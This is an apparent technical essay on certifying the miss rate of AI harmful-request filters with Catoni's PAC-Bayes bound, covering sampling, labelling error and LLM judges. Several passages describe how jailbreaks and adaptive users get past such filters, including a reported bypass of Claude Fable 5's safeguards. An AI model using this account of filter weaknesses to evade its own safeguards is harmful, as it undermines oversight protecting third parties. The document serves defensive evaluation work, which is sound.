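# Certifying the miss rate of a harmful-request filter with Catoni's PAC-Bayes bound, and what the certificate is worth when users adapt

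## What a miss-rate certificate says

A harmful-request filter is a classifier that reads a request to an AI system and returns either "block" or "allow". It runs alongside the model that writes the replies. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes the company's filters as smaller automated systems that stop its main model from responding when they detect a potentially harmful cybersecurity task. A block need not end the conversation, since Anthropic passes the request to a less capable model.

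A miss-rate certificate gives an upper limit on how often a filter lets harmful requests through, together with a stated chance that the limit is wrong. The limit is calculated from a sample, because nobody can observe every request the filter will ever receive. An auditor labels a finite set of harmful requests, runs the filter on them and counts the ones that get through. PAC-Bayes is one family of methods for computing a limit from that count, and the French mathematician Olivier Catoni introduced one of its best-known bounds.

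### Misses and false alarms

A miss, or false negative, occurs when the filter f allows a harmful request. A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when f blocks a harmless one. The miss rate R is the probability that f allows a request, given that the request is harmful.

Users see a false alarm at once and can rephrase or complain, so complaints give a developer a rough, ongoing picture of the false alarms. A miss usually goes unseen, and the harm may fall on someone outside the conversation, so the developer needs to test the filter on labelled examples to find misses.

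A filter that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero, so a certified miss rate is of little use without the false-alarm rate. Developers can reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign, and calls this over-blocking a safety margin. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse in that field "could potentially be catastrophic". In August 2026 it retrained the biology filter, and in its tests the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic says the new filter still generally triggers on harmful content, but the announcement gives no miss rate.

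Overall accuracy is also no substitute for the miss rate. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a filter that allows every request is 99.9% accurate but has a miss rate of 100%.

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) name Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, two families of safety classifiers, as models that already do this kind of filtering at scale. They add that such models typically lack formal performance guarantees.

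Filter quality had also become a reason to delay models. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. It had found them "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The quoted passage does not give a figure for that standard. Checking whether a filter meets a standard requires a number and an account of which requests the number covers.

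### The form of the statement

A typical certificate states, with 95% confidence, that the filter f allows at most a fraction B of the harmful requests drawn from D. The auditor draws a sample of m harmful requests from this probability distribution, called the audited distribution, then runs f on each and counts k misses. The observed miss rate is k/m, and B is a limit computed from the sample that is normally higher than k/m.

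Published figures are often only observed rates. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report on a detector that has Claude Fable 5 assess each conversation right after replying. At a 1% false-positive rate, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful. This detector monitors conversations rather than blocking them, but the remaining 22% is the same kind of figure as a filter's observed miss rate. It was measured on particular conversations, using the stronger classifier's verdicts as the truth. A certificate uses an observed rate to set a limit on the miss rate for future conversations.

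Written out, with S for the audit sample and β for the permitted chance of error, a certificate-issuing procedure must satisfy

$$\Pr_{S\sim D^m}\big[\,R \le B(S)\,\big] \;\ge\; 1-\beta .$$

The probability is over the draw of S. Another auditor who drew m requests from the same D would get a different k and therefore a different B. The true miss rate R is unknown but fixed, because it depends only on f and D.

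A small example shows what the 95% refers to. Suppose the filter's true miss rate is 1%, which the auditor does not know, and the audit sample contains 300 harmful requests. The auditor sets B using the ordinary exact confidence limit, which is the miss rate at which only 5% of audits would find this many misses or fewer.

| Misses among 300 | Limit B issued | Is R ≤ B true? | Chance of this result |
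|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | No | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.57% | Yes | 14.9% |
| 2 | 2.08% | Yes | 22.4% |
| 3 or more | higher still | Yes | 57.8% |

If many auditors repeated this exercise on the same filter, 4.9% of them would issue a false certificate, which is within the procedure's guaranteed limit of 5%.

The auditor who happened to see no misses certifies "at most 0.99%", which is narrowly false, and nothing in the data reveals the error. The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a true limit across all the audits it might have faced, not the probability that this particular filter's miss rate is below this particular limit. To state that probability, the auditor would have to start with a probability distribution over possible miss rates, and the calculation above uses none.

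It is also easy to confuse the two percentages in a certificate, B, which is a share of requests, and β, which is a share of audits. A 1% limit allows about 100 misses per 10,000 harmful requests, however confident the auditor is. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% doesn't change the filter, but after an audit of 300 requests that finds no misses, it raises the limit from 0.99% to 1.52%.

### How the requests must arrive

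The probabilities in the table hold only if the requests in the sample are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning each is drawn from the same distribution, independently of the others.

Suppose you draw a card from a shuffled pack, put it back and reshuffle before drawing again. Each draw has a one-in-four chance of being a heart, whatever came before, so the draws are i.i.d. If you instead deal cards from the top of the pack without putting any back, the second card still has a one-in-four chance of being a heart as long as nobody has looked at the first. But if the first turns out to be a heart, the chance for the second drops to 12 in 51, about 23.5%, so the draws are not independent. They are still exchangeable, which means that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but an exchangeable sequence, like the dealt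 cards, need not be i.i.d.

An auditor who picks 300 different requests at random from a fixed log is sampling without replacement, so the draws are not independent. If the log is large, the difference from i.i.d. sampling hardly matters.

Users who adapt to the filter are like a dealer who looks at the cards and picks the next one according to how the player has been betting. Those draws are neither i.i.d. nor exchangeable, even if the deck was shuffled beforehand. Lamb and colleagues state the corresponding condition for their own certificates, which cover classifiers that judge a prompt together with the model's response. The audit sample and the later requests must come from the same distribution, and the model, its system prompt and the distribution of prompts must stay unchanged between certification and use. If a change alters the distribution, the certificate has to be recomputed.

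### What PAC-Bayes adds

The limit in the table also requires the filter to be fixed before anyone looks at the audit data. This condition is easier to break without noticing than the first.

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a filter, each with a true miss rate of 1%, and keeps the one that misses the fewest of the 300 audit requests. If the versions' misses were independent, at least one version would miss none of the requests in about 63% of audits. The developer would then select that version, apply the ordinary limit and announce a miss rate of "at most 0.99%", which would be false even though the calculation for each version looks sound. Real versions of one filter tend to miss the same requests, which makes a false announcement less likely, but its probability stays above the intended 5% unless all the versions miss exactly the same requests.

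One solution is to choose the filter on some data and audit it on other data. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) note in *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* that this gives valid limits for i.i.d. data, but it withholds examples from training, typically 10 to 35% of them. This is a problem when labelled harmful requests are scarce.

PAC-Bayes is the other solution. Before seeing the audit data, the developer writes down a prior, a weighting over all the filters that might be chosen. After seeing the data, the developer chooses a posterior, a second weighting, which may put all its weight on a single filter. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the sample, the limit holds for every possible posterior at once, so the guarantee covers the developer's choice however it was made. The limit applies to the average miss rate of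 a filter picked at random according to the posterior. If the posterior puts all its weight on one filter, this average is that filter's miss rate.

Choosing among versions of the filter raises the limit on the miss rate by an amount that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the posterior has moved from the prior. In Catoni's bound, a positive number λ sets the balance between this term and the observed misses. For the 20 versions above, with equal prior weights, choosing one gives a KL divergence of log 20, or about 3.0 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). Choosing among millions of possible parameter settings can raise the limit much more.

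Despite its name, the prior doesn't have to express anyone's beliefs, and the developer doesn't have to derive the posterior from it using Bayes' rule. The limit is valid for any prior the developer fixes without looking at the sample, though a badly chosen prior makes the limit loose.

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", an idea in learning theory that predates PAC-Bayes. "Probably" corresponds to the confidence 1 − β, and "approximately" to the permitted error rate. David McAllester's *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1999) combined such guarantees with priors and posteriors, and Matthias Seeger proved a tighter form in 2002. Catoni's 2007 monograph developed the family of bounds named after him, though Picard-Weibel and colleagues trace a simpler version to his 2004 work.

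### Users who respond to the filter

PAC-Bayes thus removes the restriction on how the developer may choose the filter, but the certificate still applies only to requests drawn from D. Users may send requests from a different distribution.

Anthropic defines jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. It separates narrow ones, which unblock a specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unblock a wide range. An adaptive attacker is a user who chooses prompts in response to how the filter behaves. An auditor needs to distinguish the technique from the attacker because known jailbreaks can go into a static test set, a collection of prompts assembled without reference to the filter under test. An audit of requests drawn at random from that set can yield a valid certificate, and Lamb and colleagues expressly allow the certified distribution to include adversarial prompts. The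 certificate may no longer hold when an attacker chooses the next prompt based on what this filter did with the last one.

A similar case occurred in June 2026, when researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Claude Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities. The US government learned of their report and placed export controls on the model. Anthropic then suspended access for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic thought the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, which several weaker models could also do. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

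A certificate for the June filter would have lost its basis twice in those weeks, first when the prompts changed in response to the filter and again when Anthropic retrained the filter in response to those prompts. The 99% figure covers only one technique, which was already known at the time of retraining.

Anthropic also writes that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks, so an auditor cannot assume that no one will find a new one. A certificate computed before users start searching for jailbreaks remains correct about D. The open question is whether it still bounds the miss rate once users have studied the filter and, if not, what the auditor would have to sample or assume to issue a certificate that does.

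## Defining a miss and drawing the audit sample

Before counting any misses, the auditor has to construct the audited distribution D by deciding which policy defines a harmful request, where to get the requests, how to handle duplicates, and whether to count prompts, conversations or users. Two auditors who decide differently can certify quite different miss rates for the same filter without either making a mistake.

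### The policy

Public datasets for testing guardrail models, as developers often call these filters, differ on what counts as harmful. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined nine of them into one benchmark. The nine used different names for similar violations, and some marked items only as safe or unsafe, so Mo and colleagues merged the categories into 15 and relabelled all 32,460 items. Three language models from different companies first labelled each item, and they agreed on both the verdict and the categories for 20,133 items. Human annotators settled the other 12,327, or 38%.

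The policies in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* show how much definitions of unsafe content can differ. NVIDIA's prompt for one of its Nemotron guardrails lists 23 unsafe categories, including profanity, copyright and "Unauthorized Advice". Artificial Analysis wrote its own policy for another model, which takes its policy at run time. That policy covers nine areas of harm, exempts benign mentions in education, news or fiction, and lists a request for a steamy romance scene between consenting adults as an example of a safe prompt. NVIDIA's list includes "Sexual" with no such exemption, so allowing the same request could be a miss under NVIDIA's policy.

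Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, certify filters against prompt injection (instructions planted in text that a model reads) and leaks of a system's confidential instructions. The two policies above don't mention either threat.

A certificate therefore has to state the policy and who applied it. Lamb and colleagues assume that every item has one fixed true label, but people applying a written policy will disagree about borderline requests. The auditor can get a fixed label by choosing a rule in advance, such as the majority vote of three trained annotators. R is then the miss rate on requests labeled harmful under this rule.

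### Prompts, conversations and users

Artificial Analysis scored single prompts and left out the model's replies. It lists multi-turn conversations among the things future benchmarks should cover. Counting single prompts is simple, but a user can spread a harmful request over several turns that each look innocent, and an audit that labels each prompt separately would then find none of them harmful.

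Prompts from one conversation are also not independent. Suppose 300 harmful prompts come from 30 conversations, ten from each, and the filter treats all the prompts in a conversation alike. The audit then has only 30 independent outcomes. If it finds no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 9.5%, compared with 0.99% for 300 independent prompts.

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) faced the same problem in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, where they trained a predictor to warn from camera images that a drone was about to crash. Because successive images from one flight are far from independent, they treated each flight as a single item. The flights are i.i.d. because each goes through a separately drawn environment. The predictor misses a flight if the drone crashes without any earlier warning.

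An auditor can treat conversations in the same way, but has to choose a counting rule. Suppose each conversation contains ten harmful prompts and the filter misses 1% of prompts. If a conversation counts as missed when the filter allows any of the ten, the conversation miss rate is between 1% and 10%, depending on how the misses cluster. If it counts as missed only when the filter allows all ten, the rate is at most 1%. The second rule suits a product that ends the conversation at the first block, provided the block comes before the harm. The first rule is safer if the user can continue after a block.

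One user may also hold many conversations, which makes those conversations dependent, and an auditor can go further and sample users or attackers instead.

### Where the requests come from

The three datasets that Artificial Analysis used illustrate the main sources. ToxicChat contains prompts that people sent to a public demonstration of the Vicuna chatbot, about 7% of them toxic. WildGuardTest mixes synthetic and human-written examples. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, all written by hand, and the safe ones deliberately contain words that often appear in unsafe requests.

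A random sample from ToxicChat could support a certificate about the people who used the demonstration its prompts came from. The coverage of a certificate based on XSTest is less clear, because XSTest does not draw its prompts from a larger population. The observed miss rate is still informative, but a confidence limit has no clear distribution D to refer to.

Results on one source can be a poor predictor of results on another. Mo and colleagues trained guardrails on seven of nine sources and tested them on the other two, ToxicChat and a moderation dataset from OpenAI. One model, Qwen3Guard-8B, had an F1 score on unsafe items (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 91 on held-out items from the training sources but 37 on the new ones. Part of that drop may come from ToxicChat's low share of harmful items, which by itself lowers F1, but accuracy also fell, from 89% to 81%.

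For a filter in use, the natural source of the audit sample is the product's own traffic, but this can require a lot of labelling. If one request in a thousand is harmful, an auditor who wants 300 harmful requests has to label about 300,000. Most auditors will be tempted to shortlist requests with keywords or another classifier, but the shortlist will leave out any harmful request that the tool doesn't detect. The section on labelling errors below works out how much this weakens the audit.

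### Copies and near-copies

Suppose an auditor draws 300 harmful requests from traffic, and 30 of them are the same popular jailbreak, pasted word for word by different users. The filter allows the jailbreak every time and blocks everything else, so the observed miss rate is 10%. If the auditor first removes duplicates, 271 distinct texts remain, with one miss, and the rate is 0.37%. The first figure is correct for requests and the second for distinct texts. Harm depends on how many requests get through, so the audit sample for a certificate about live use should normally keep the duplicates.

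Repeats of this kind don't violate the i.i.d. condition, because a random sample contains the popular jailbreak about as often as traffic does. Copies do cause trouble when the auditor creates them. If a developer writes six seed prompts and generates 50 rewrites of each, the 300 results may carry little more information than six. With no misses, six independent draws give an upper limit of 39% on the miss rate.

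Copies of training texts can also end up in the audit. Jawad and colleagues drop exact duplicates before they split their data into training, certification and test sets, so no text appears in two sets, but near-copies remain. An auditor who knows which seed each rewrite came from can keep all the rewrites of a seed in the same set, then use one per seed in the audit.

### Why overall error is not the miss rate

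Many bounds in the learning literature cover a classifier's overall error, which counts misses and false alarms together. Let π be the share of requests that are harmful and F the false-alarm rate. Then

$$\text{overall error} \;=\; \pi R + (1-\pi)F .$$

If a certificate says that overall error is at most E, the auditor knows only that πR cannot exceed E, since F might be zero. This gives

$$R \;\le\; \frac{E}{\pi}.$$

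The best E that Lamb and colleagues certify on one large dataset is about 0.17. With that value, the limit on the miss rate is 0.34 when half the sample is harmful. When 5% is harmful, the formula gives 3.4, which is uninformative because a miss rate can't exceed 1. An overall bound limits the miss rate only when E is smaller than π.

Figures from Farid and colleagues show the same effect in a real system. In one drone experiment, their method bounded overall error at 12.8%, and the drone crashed in 25.3% of simulated flights without the predictor. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an upper bound of 51% on the share of crashes missed. Farid and colleagues call this kind of conversion loose and instead derive separate bounds for misses and false alarms.

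They also constructed a case in which the worst outcome occurs. An observation and an unseen disturbance are each uniform between −1 and 1, and a failure occurs when their sum is at least 1, which happens 12.5% of the time. The predictor with the lowest overall error never predicts a failure, and more data would not change that. A developer who trains a filter to minimise overall error on mostly harmless traffic pushes it toward never flagging a request.

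### Counting only the harmful requests

The remedy is to count misses only among the harmful requests. Suppose the auditor draws n requests i.i.d. from the traffic distribution D, labels them all, and finds m harmful ones. Given the labels, those m requests are i.i.d. draws from the harmful part of D. Jawad and colleagues state this as their sampling assumption and compute their limit from only m and the number of misses.

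The number m is random, but the error guarantee still holds. If the procedure is wrong with probability at most β for each possible value of m, its average probability of error over those values is also at most β. When m is zero, the auditor reports a limit of 1.

In a hypothetical sample of 6,000 requests, 300 are harmful. The filter misses three of these and raises 57 false alarms, for a total of 60 errors. The exact 95% upper limit on the overall error rate is about 1.24%, and dividing it by the harmful share, π = 5%, gives an upper limit of about 25% on the miss rate. Calculating the limit directly from the three misses in 300 harmful requests gives 2.56%. Both calculations use the same labels, and the second doesn't require knowing π.

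The 5,700 harmless requests therefore contribute nothing to the certificate. Farid and colleagues make the general point that the number of examples from the rarer class limits how tight such a bound can be.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for separate kinds of error

Researchers have also built this separation into PAC-Bayes bounds, for classifiers that the developer chooses using the audit data. Morvant, Koço and Ralaivola (2012), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound on Confusion Matrix for Multi-Class Classification*, bounded the confusion matrix, a table giving the rate at which a classifier puts each true class into each wrong one. Each row is conditional on the true class, so a miss rate is one of its entries. With Q classes and m₋ examples in the smallest, the gap between the observed and true matrices, measured by the operator norm (the largest singular value), is at most

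$$\sqrt{\frac{8Q}{m_- - 8Q}\left[\mathrm{KL}+\ln\frac{m_-}{4\beta}\right]}$$

with probability at least 1 − β. No single entry can differ by more than this. The dependence on the smallest class is what one would hope for, but the constants are large. With three classes, 300 examples in the smallest, β = 5% and a KL divergence of zero, the permitted gap is 0.80. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 128,000 examples in the smallest class.

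In *Controlling Multiple Errors Simultaneously with a PAC-Bayes Bound*, Adams, Shawe-Taylor and Guedj let the user divide all outcomes into M types, and they limit the divergence between the types' observed and true frequencies. The limits hold for every weighting of the types at once, so a developer can decide after the audit that misses matter ten times as much as false alarms, without recalculating for each possible weighting. They note that limits on individual errors are much easier to extract from their bound than from the norm that Morvant and colleagues used.

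Their frequencies are shares of all requests, so at first sight the auditor still has to divide by π. There is a way round this. Take three types: harmful and allowed, harmful and blocked, and harmless. The divergence then splits into one part for the share of harmful requests and another for the misses among them. Dropping the first part, which is never negative, leaves

$$\mathrm{kl}\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\,\Big\|\,R\right)\;\le\;\frac{1}{m}\left[\mathrm{KL}+\ln\frac{\xi}{\beta}\right],$$

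where kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1−a) ln((1−a)/(1−b)) and ξ is a factor that depends on n and M. The total n now matters only through the logarithm of ξ. For a filter fixed in advance that misses none of 300 harmful requests among 6,000, ξ is about 6,300 and the limit is 3.8%, against 0.99% from the ordinary exact calculation. The difference is the price of controlling every type of error, and every posterior, at the same time.

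### When the labels are wrong

All these limits depend on the labels being correct. Two kinds of labelling error distort the miss rate, one far more than the other.

Suppose a share η of the requests labelled harmful are in fact harmless. The miss rate that the audit measures is then a mixture, (1−η)R plus η times the rate at which the filter allows the harmless ones. In the worst case the filter blocks all the harmless ones, which makes it look better than it is, so

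$$R \;\le\; \frac{B}{1-\eta}.$$

With B = 2% and η = 10%, the limit rises only to 2.2%. If the filter correctly allows many of these requests, the audit counts them as misses, so the original limit was already too high.

Now suppose that a share ν of the truly harmful requests never entered the sample, because the labeller took them for harmless or a shortlist left them out. The audit has no information about them, and the filter may miss every one. Then

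$$R \;\le\; (1-\nu)B+\nu .$$

With B = 2% and ν = 5%, the miss rate can reach 6.9%. A larger audit sample doesn't help much, because this limit can't fall below ν. When both errors are present, B/(1−η) replaces B in the second formula.

| Harmless share of the sample, η | Harmful requests left out, ν | Limit on R when B = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 0 | 2.2% |
| 0 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 0 | 5% | 6.9% |
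| 10% | 5% | 7.1% |

The worst case for ν is plausible. If the labelling tool mistakes a disguised harmful request for a harmless one, the filter may well do the same, especially if both are language models trained on similar data.

Estimating ν takes a lot of work when harm is rare. Suppose a labeller reviews 100,000 requests and correctly marks 1,000 as harmful. Experts then check a random 3,000 of the remaining 99,000 and find nothing harmful. The 95% upper limit on the harmful share of the remainder is 0.1%, or about 99 requests. These would be 9% of all harmful requests, so the certificate could not go below 9% even though the check found nothing. The 95% limit also has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the auditor must divide β between the check and the audit.

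### Correcting for automated judges

Language models now do much of this labelling, and recent work offers ways to correct for their mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Applied to harmful requests, let q₁ be the share of harmful items that the judge flags, q₀ the share of harmless items that it passes, and p̂ the share of all items that it flags. The corrected estimate of the harmful share is

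$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

A smaller set with human labels supplies q₀ and q₁, and their confidence interval includes the uncertainty in both.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested 90% intervals with and without the correction on 1,000 random splits of the data. In some settings, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true value. The corrected intervals contained it about as often as they should, but they were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average, which is too wide to certify a miss rate of a few per cent.

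When harmful requests are rare, the correction is very sensitive to errors in the judge's pass rate on harmless requests. Suppose a filter allows 99,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a judge flags 90% of harmful requests and passes 99% of harmless ones. The judge will flag about 1,079 requests, 989 of them harmless, and the formula recovers the correct figure of 100. But if the judge really passes 98.9% of harmless requests and the auditor still enters 99%, the estimate is 211. A calibration set of 1,000 harmless requests measures this pass rate only to within about 0.6 percentage points.

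Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, put the correction into a certification test. The system passes if its true failure rate is convincingly below a tolerance α. The judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, TPR and FPR, turn α into the rate of reported failures one would expect at that tolerance, α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR)α. Because a small human-labelled set supplies those rates, Feng and colleagues lower the pass mark to allow for their uncertainty. At 5% error it is

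$$\alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J}+\frac{\alpha^2\,\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{n_1}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{n_0}},$$

where n_J is the number of judge-labelled items and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of human-labelled failures and successes.

Feng and colleagues' main illustration uses a tolerance of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge. Those sample sizes are too small at the tolerances that matter for a filter. With a tolerance of α = 2%, a judge with TPR = 90% and FPR = 5%, and two failures among the 100 human labels, a system passes only if the judge reports a failure rate below 3.1%. The judge would report failures about 5% of the time even for a flawless system, so such a system would almost never pass. Feng and colleagues also find that for weaker judges, testing on the human labels alone works better.

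All these corrections also need the judge's error rates to be the same on the calibration set as on the audit. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when they differ. He summarises a judge's quality by J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 when it graded one model's answers and 0.09 when it graded another's. Using the same calibration for two models can even reverse their estimated ranking, because dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch.

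A filter audit can have the same mismatch, because the auditor needs to estimate how many of the allowed requests are harmful. Harmful examples for calibration are easiest to find among blocked requests, but a classifier has already detected those. A judge that flags 90% of the harmful requests that were blocked may flag a far smaller share of those that got through. The human labels therefore have to include a random sample of allowed requests, where harmful examples are rarest and take the most labelling to find.

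## Computing Catoni's bound step by step

Suppose an auditor has drawn m = 2,000 harmful requests from D, trusts the labels, and finds that the filter misses k = 20 of them, an observed miss rate of 1%. The certified miss rate must exceed 1% by an amount that depends on the bound and on a number λ that the auditor picks.

Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, proved the following. Fix a prior P and a number λ > 0 before the audit. Then, with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the sample, every posterior Q satisfies

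$$R(Q)\;\le\;\frac{1-\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{\lambda\, r(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\beta)}{m}\right)}{1-e^{-\lambda/m}} .$$

r(Q) is the observed miss rate averaged over filters, weighted by Q, and R(Q) is the same average of the true miss rate. If Q puts all its weight on one filter, r(Q) is k/m and R(Q) is that filter's R.

In the running example the developer fixed the filter before the audit, so the prior can put all its weight on it. The posterior is then the same as the prior and the KL divergence is zero. At 95% confidence, β = 0.05 and ln(1/β) = 2.996. With λ = 1,000, the calculation is

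$$\frac{1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{10+0+2.996}{2000}\right)}{1-e^{-0.5}}=\frac{0.006477}{0.3935}=0.01646 .$$

The certificate therefore reads "at most 1.65%, with 95% confidence".

### Why the bound holds

An audit is misleading when, by chance, the filter misses a much smaller share of the sampled requests than its true miss rate. The proof uses a score that is large in exactly those audits. The score averages 1, so it is rarely large.

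Start with one filter f and one sampled request. Let X be 1 if f misses the request and 0 if it doesn't, and write t = λ/m. Then e^(−tX) equals e^(−t) with probability R(f) and 1 otherwise, so its average, known as an exponential moment, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-tX}\big]=1-R(f)+R(f)\,e^{-t}=1-c\,R(f),\qquad c=1-e^{-t}.$$

This is exact. Catoni says that earlier versions of his work used an approximation here, and that keeping the exact expression gave simpler and tighter results.

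Next, combine the m requests. Since λr(f) is t times the total number of misses, e^(−λr(f)) is a product of m factors, one for each request. **This is the step that uses independence**: the average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the outcomes are independent (or at least behave that way for this purpose). It gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda r(f)}\big]=\big(1-c\,R(f)\big)^m .$$

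Prompts from the same conversation are not independent, so the later section on live requests replaces this step with one that allows dependent prompts.

Catoni's proof doesn't need the requests to be identically distributed. If each request has its own probability of a miss, the product is at most what it would be if every request had the average probability, so the argument still bounds that average. Identical distribution lets the auditor treat the average as the miss rate for the next request from D.

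Now define the score

$$W(f)=\frac{e^{-\lambda r(f)}}{\big(1-c\,R(f)\big)^m},$$

which averages exactly 1 over all possible audits. The auditor can't calculate W(f), because R(f) is unknown, but the proof only needs its average. Suppose the true miss rate is 2%, so that an audit of 2,000 requests finds 40 misses on average. With λ = 1,000, W is about 0.015 in an audit that finds 40 misses and about 331 in one that finds only 20.

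The third step averages W over the prior as well as over audits. For each filter the average over audits is 1, so the overall average is also 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\,\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P}\big[W(f)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[W(f)\big]=1 .$$

**This step is why the prior must be fixed beforehand.** We can swap the order of the two averages only if the weights in P don't depend on the sample S. Otherwise a developer with 20 versions could wait for the results, put the whole prior on the luckiest version and report a KL divergence of zero, even though W no longer averages 1 for a version selected because it was lucky.

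The prior can also depend on the sample in a less obvious way. In *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) obtain one prior by passing another through a fixed conversion rule. They warn that if the rule depends on the sample, so does the resulting prior, and Catoni's bound no longer applies. A filter developer would make the same mistake by using audit requests to set the blocking threshold that every filter in the prior shares.

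Markov's inequality now supplies the confidence level. A non-negative quantity that averages 1 can reach 1/β with probability at most β. With β = 0.05, the prior average of W reaches 20 in at most 5% of audits. In all the others,

$$\ln \mathbb{E}_{f\sim P}\big[W(f)\big]\;\le\;\ln(1/\beta).$$

So far this concerns the prior, while the developer wants a statement about the posterior. The change of measure connects them. For any posterior Q whose filters all have positive weight in P,

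$$\ln \mathbb{E}_{f\sim P}\big[W(f)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\big[\ln W(f)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P).$$

To see why, take a finite set of filters. The average of W under P is at least the average of W(f)P(f)/Q(f) under Q. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The logarithm of W(f)P(f)/Q(f) is ln W(f) + ln(P(f)/Q(f)), and the average of the second term under Q is −KL(Q‖P). Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, traces this result to Kullback for finite sets and to Donsker and Varadhan in general.

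The change of measure has no chance of error, so it holds for every Q in the same audit. The proof's only chance of error comes from applying Markov's inequality, which doesn't involve Q. The developer may therefore choose Q after seeing the results.

Combining the last two displays and writing out ln W(f) gives

$$-\lambda r(Q)-m\,\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\big[\ln(1-c\,R(f))\big]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\beta).$$

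The function −ln(1 − cx) curves upwards, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least its value at the average miss rate R(Q). Replacing the average with that value leaves

$$-\lambda r(Q)-m\ln\big(1-c\,R(Q)\big)\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\beta).$$

Solving for R(Q) gives Catoni's bound. If Q contains only one filter, this second use of Jensen's inequality loses nothing.

We can check the formula against the earlier example. For a single filter fixed in advance, the certificate is false exactly when W exceeds 1/β = 20. With a true miss rate of 2% and λ = 1,000, W is about 27 at 25 misses and about 16 at 26, so the certificate should be false at 25 misses and true at 26. The formula gives limits of 1.96% and 2.02%, which are below and above the true rate, as expected.

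Catoni also proves a version of the bound for a product that draws one filter f from Q and keeps it, instead of drawing a new one for every request. This version replaces r(Q) with f's observed miss rate and KL(Q‖P) with ln(Q(f)/P(f)). Its confidence level covers the random choice of f as well as the sample.

### What λ does

Catoni gives a slightly looser form of the bound that makes the role of λ easier to see:

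$$R(Q)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-e^{-\lambda/m}}\left[\frac{\lambda}{m}\,r(Q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\beta)}{m}\right].$$

With m = 2,000 and λ = 1,000, the bound multiplies the observed miss rate by 1.27 and adds 0.127 percentage points for each nat of KL divergence or of ln(1/β). In the example, the bound is 1.27% + 0.38% = 1.65%. With λ = 100, the multiplier falls to 1.03, but each nat adds 1.03 percentage points. With λ = 10,000, the multiplier rises to 5.03, though each nat adds only 0.05 points.

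A larger λ therefore suits an audit with fewer misses. The table gives limits from the original formula at 95% confidence for 2,000 requests and a KL divergence of zero.

| Misses among 2,000 | λ = 300 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.07% | 0.38% | 0.19% |
| 20 | 2.15% | 1.65% | 2.11% |
| 100 | 6.43% | 6.65% | 9.48% |

λ also determines which posterior gives the lowest limit. Both Catoni and Bokov and colleagues show that, for a fixed λ, it is the Gibbs posterior, which multiplies each filter's prior weight by e^(−λr(f)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With λ = 1,000 and 2,000 requests, each additional miss multiplies a filter's weight by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. A larger λ concentrates the weight on the filters with the fewest misses, which usually raises the KL divergence.

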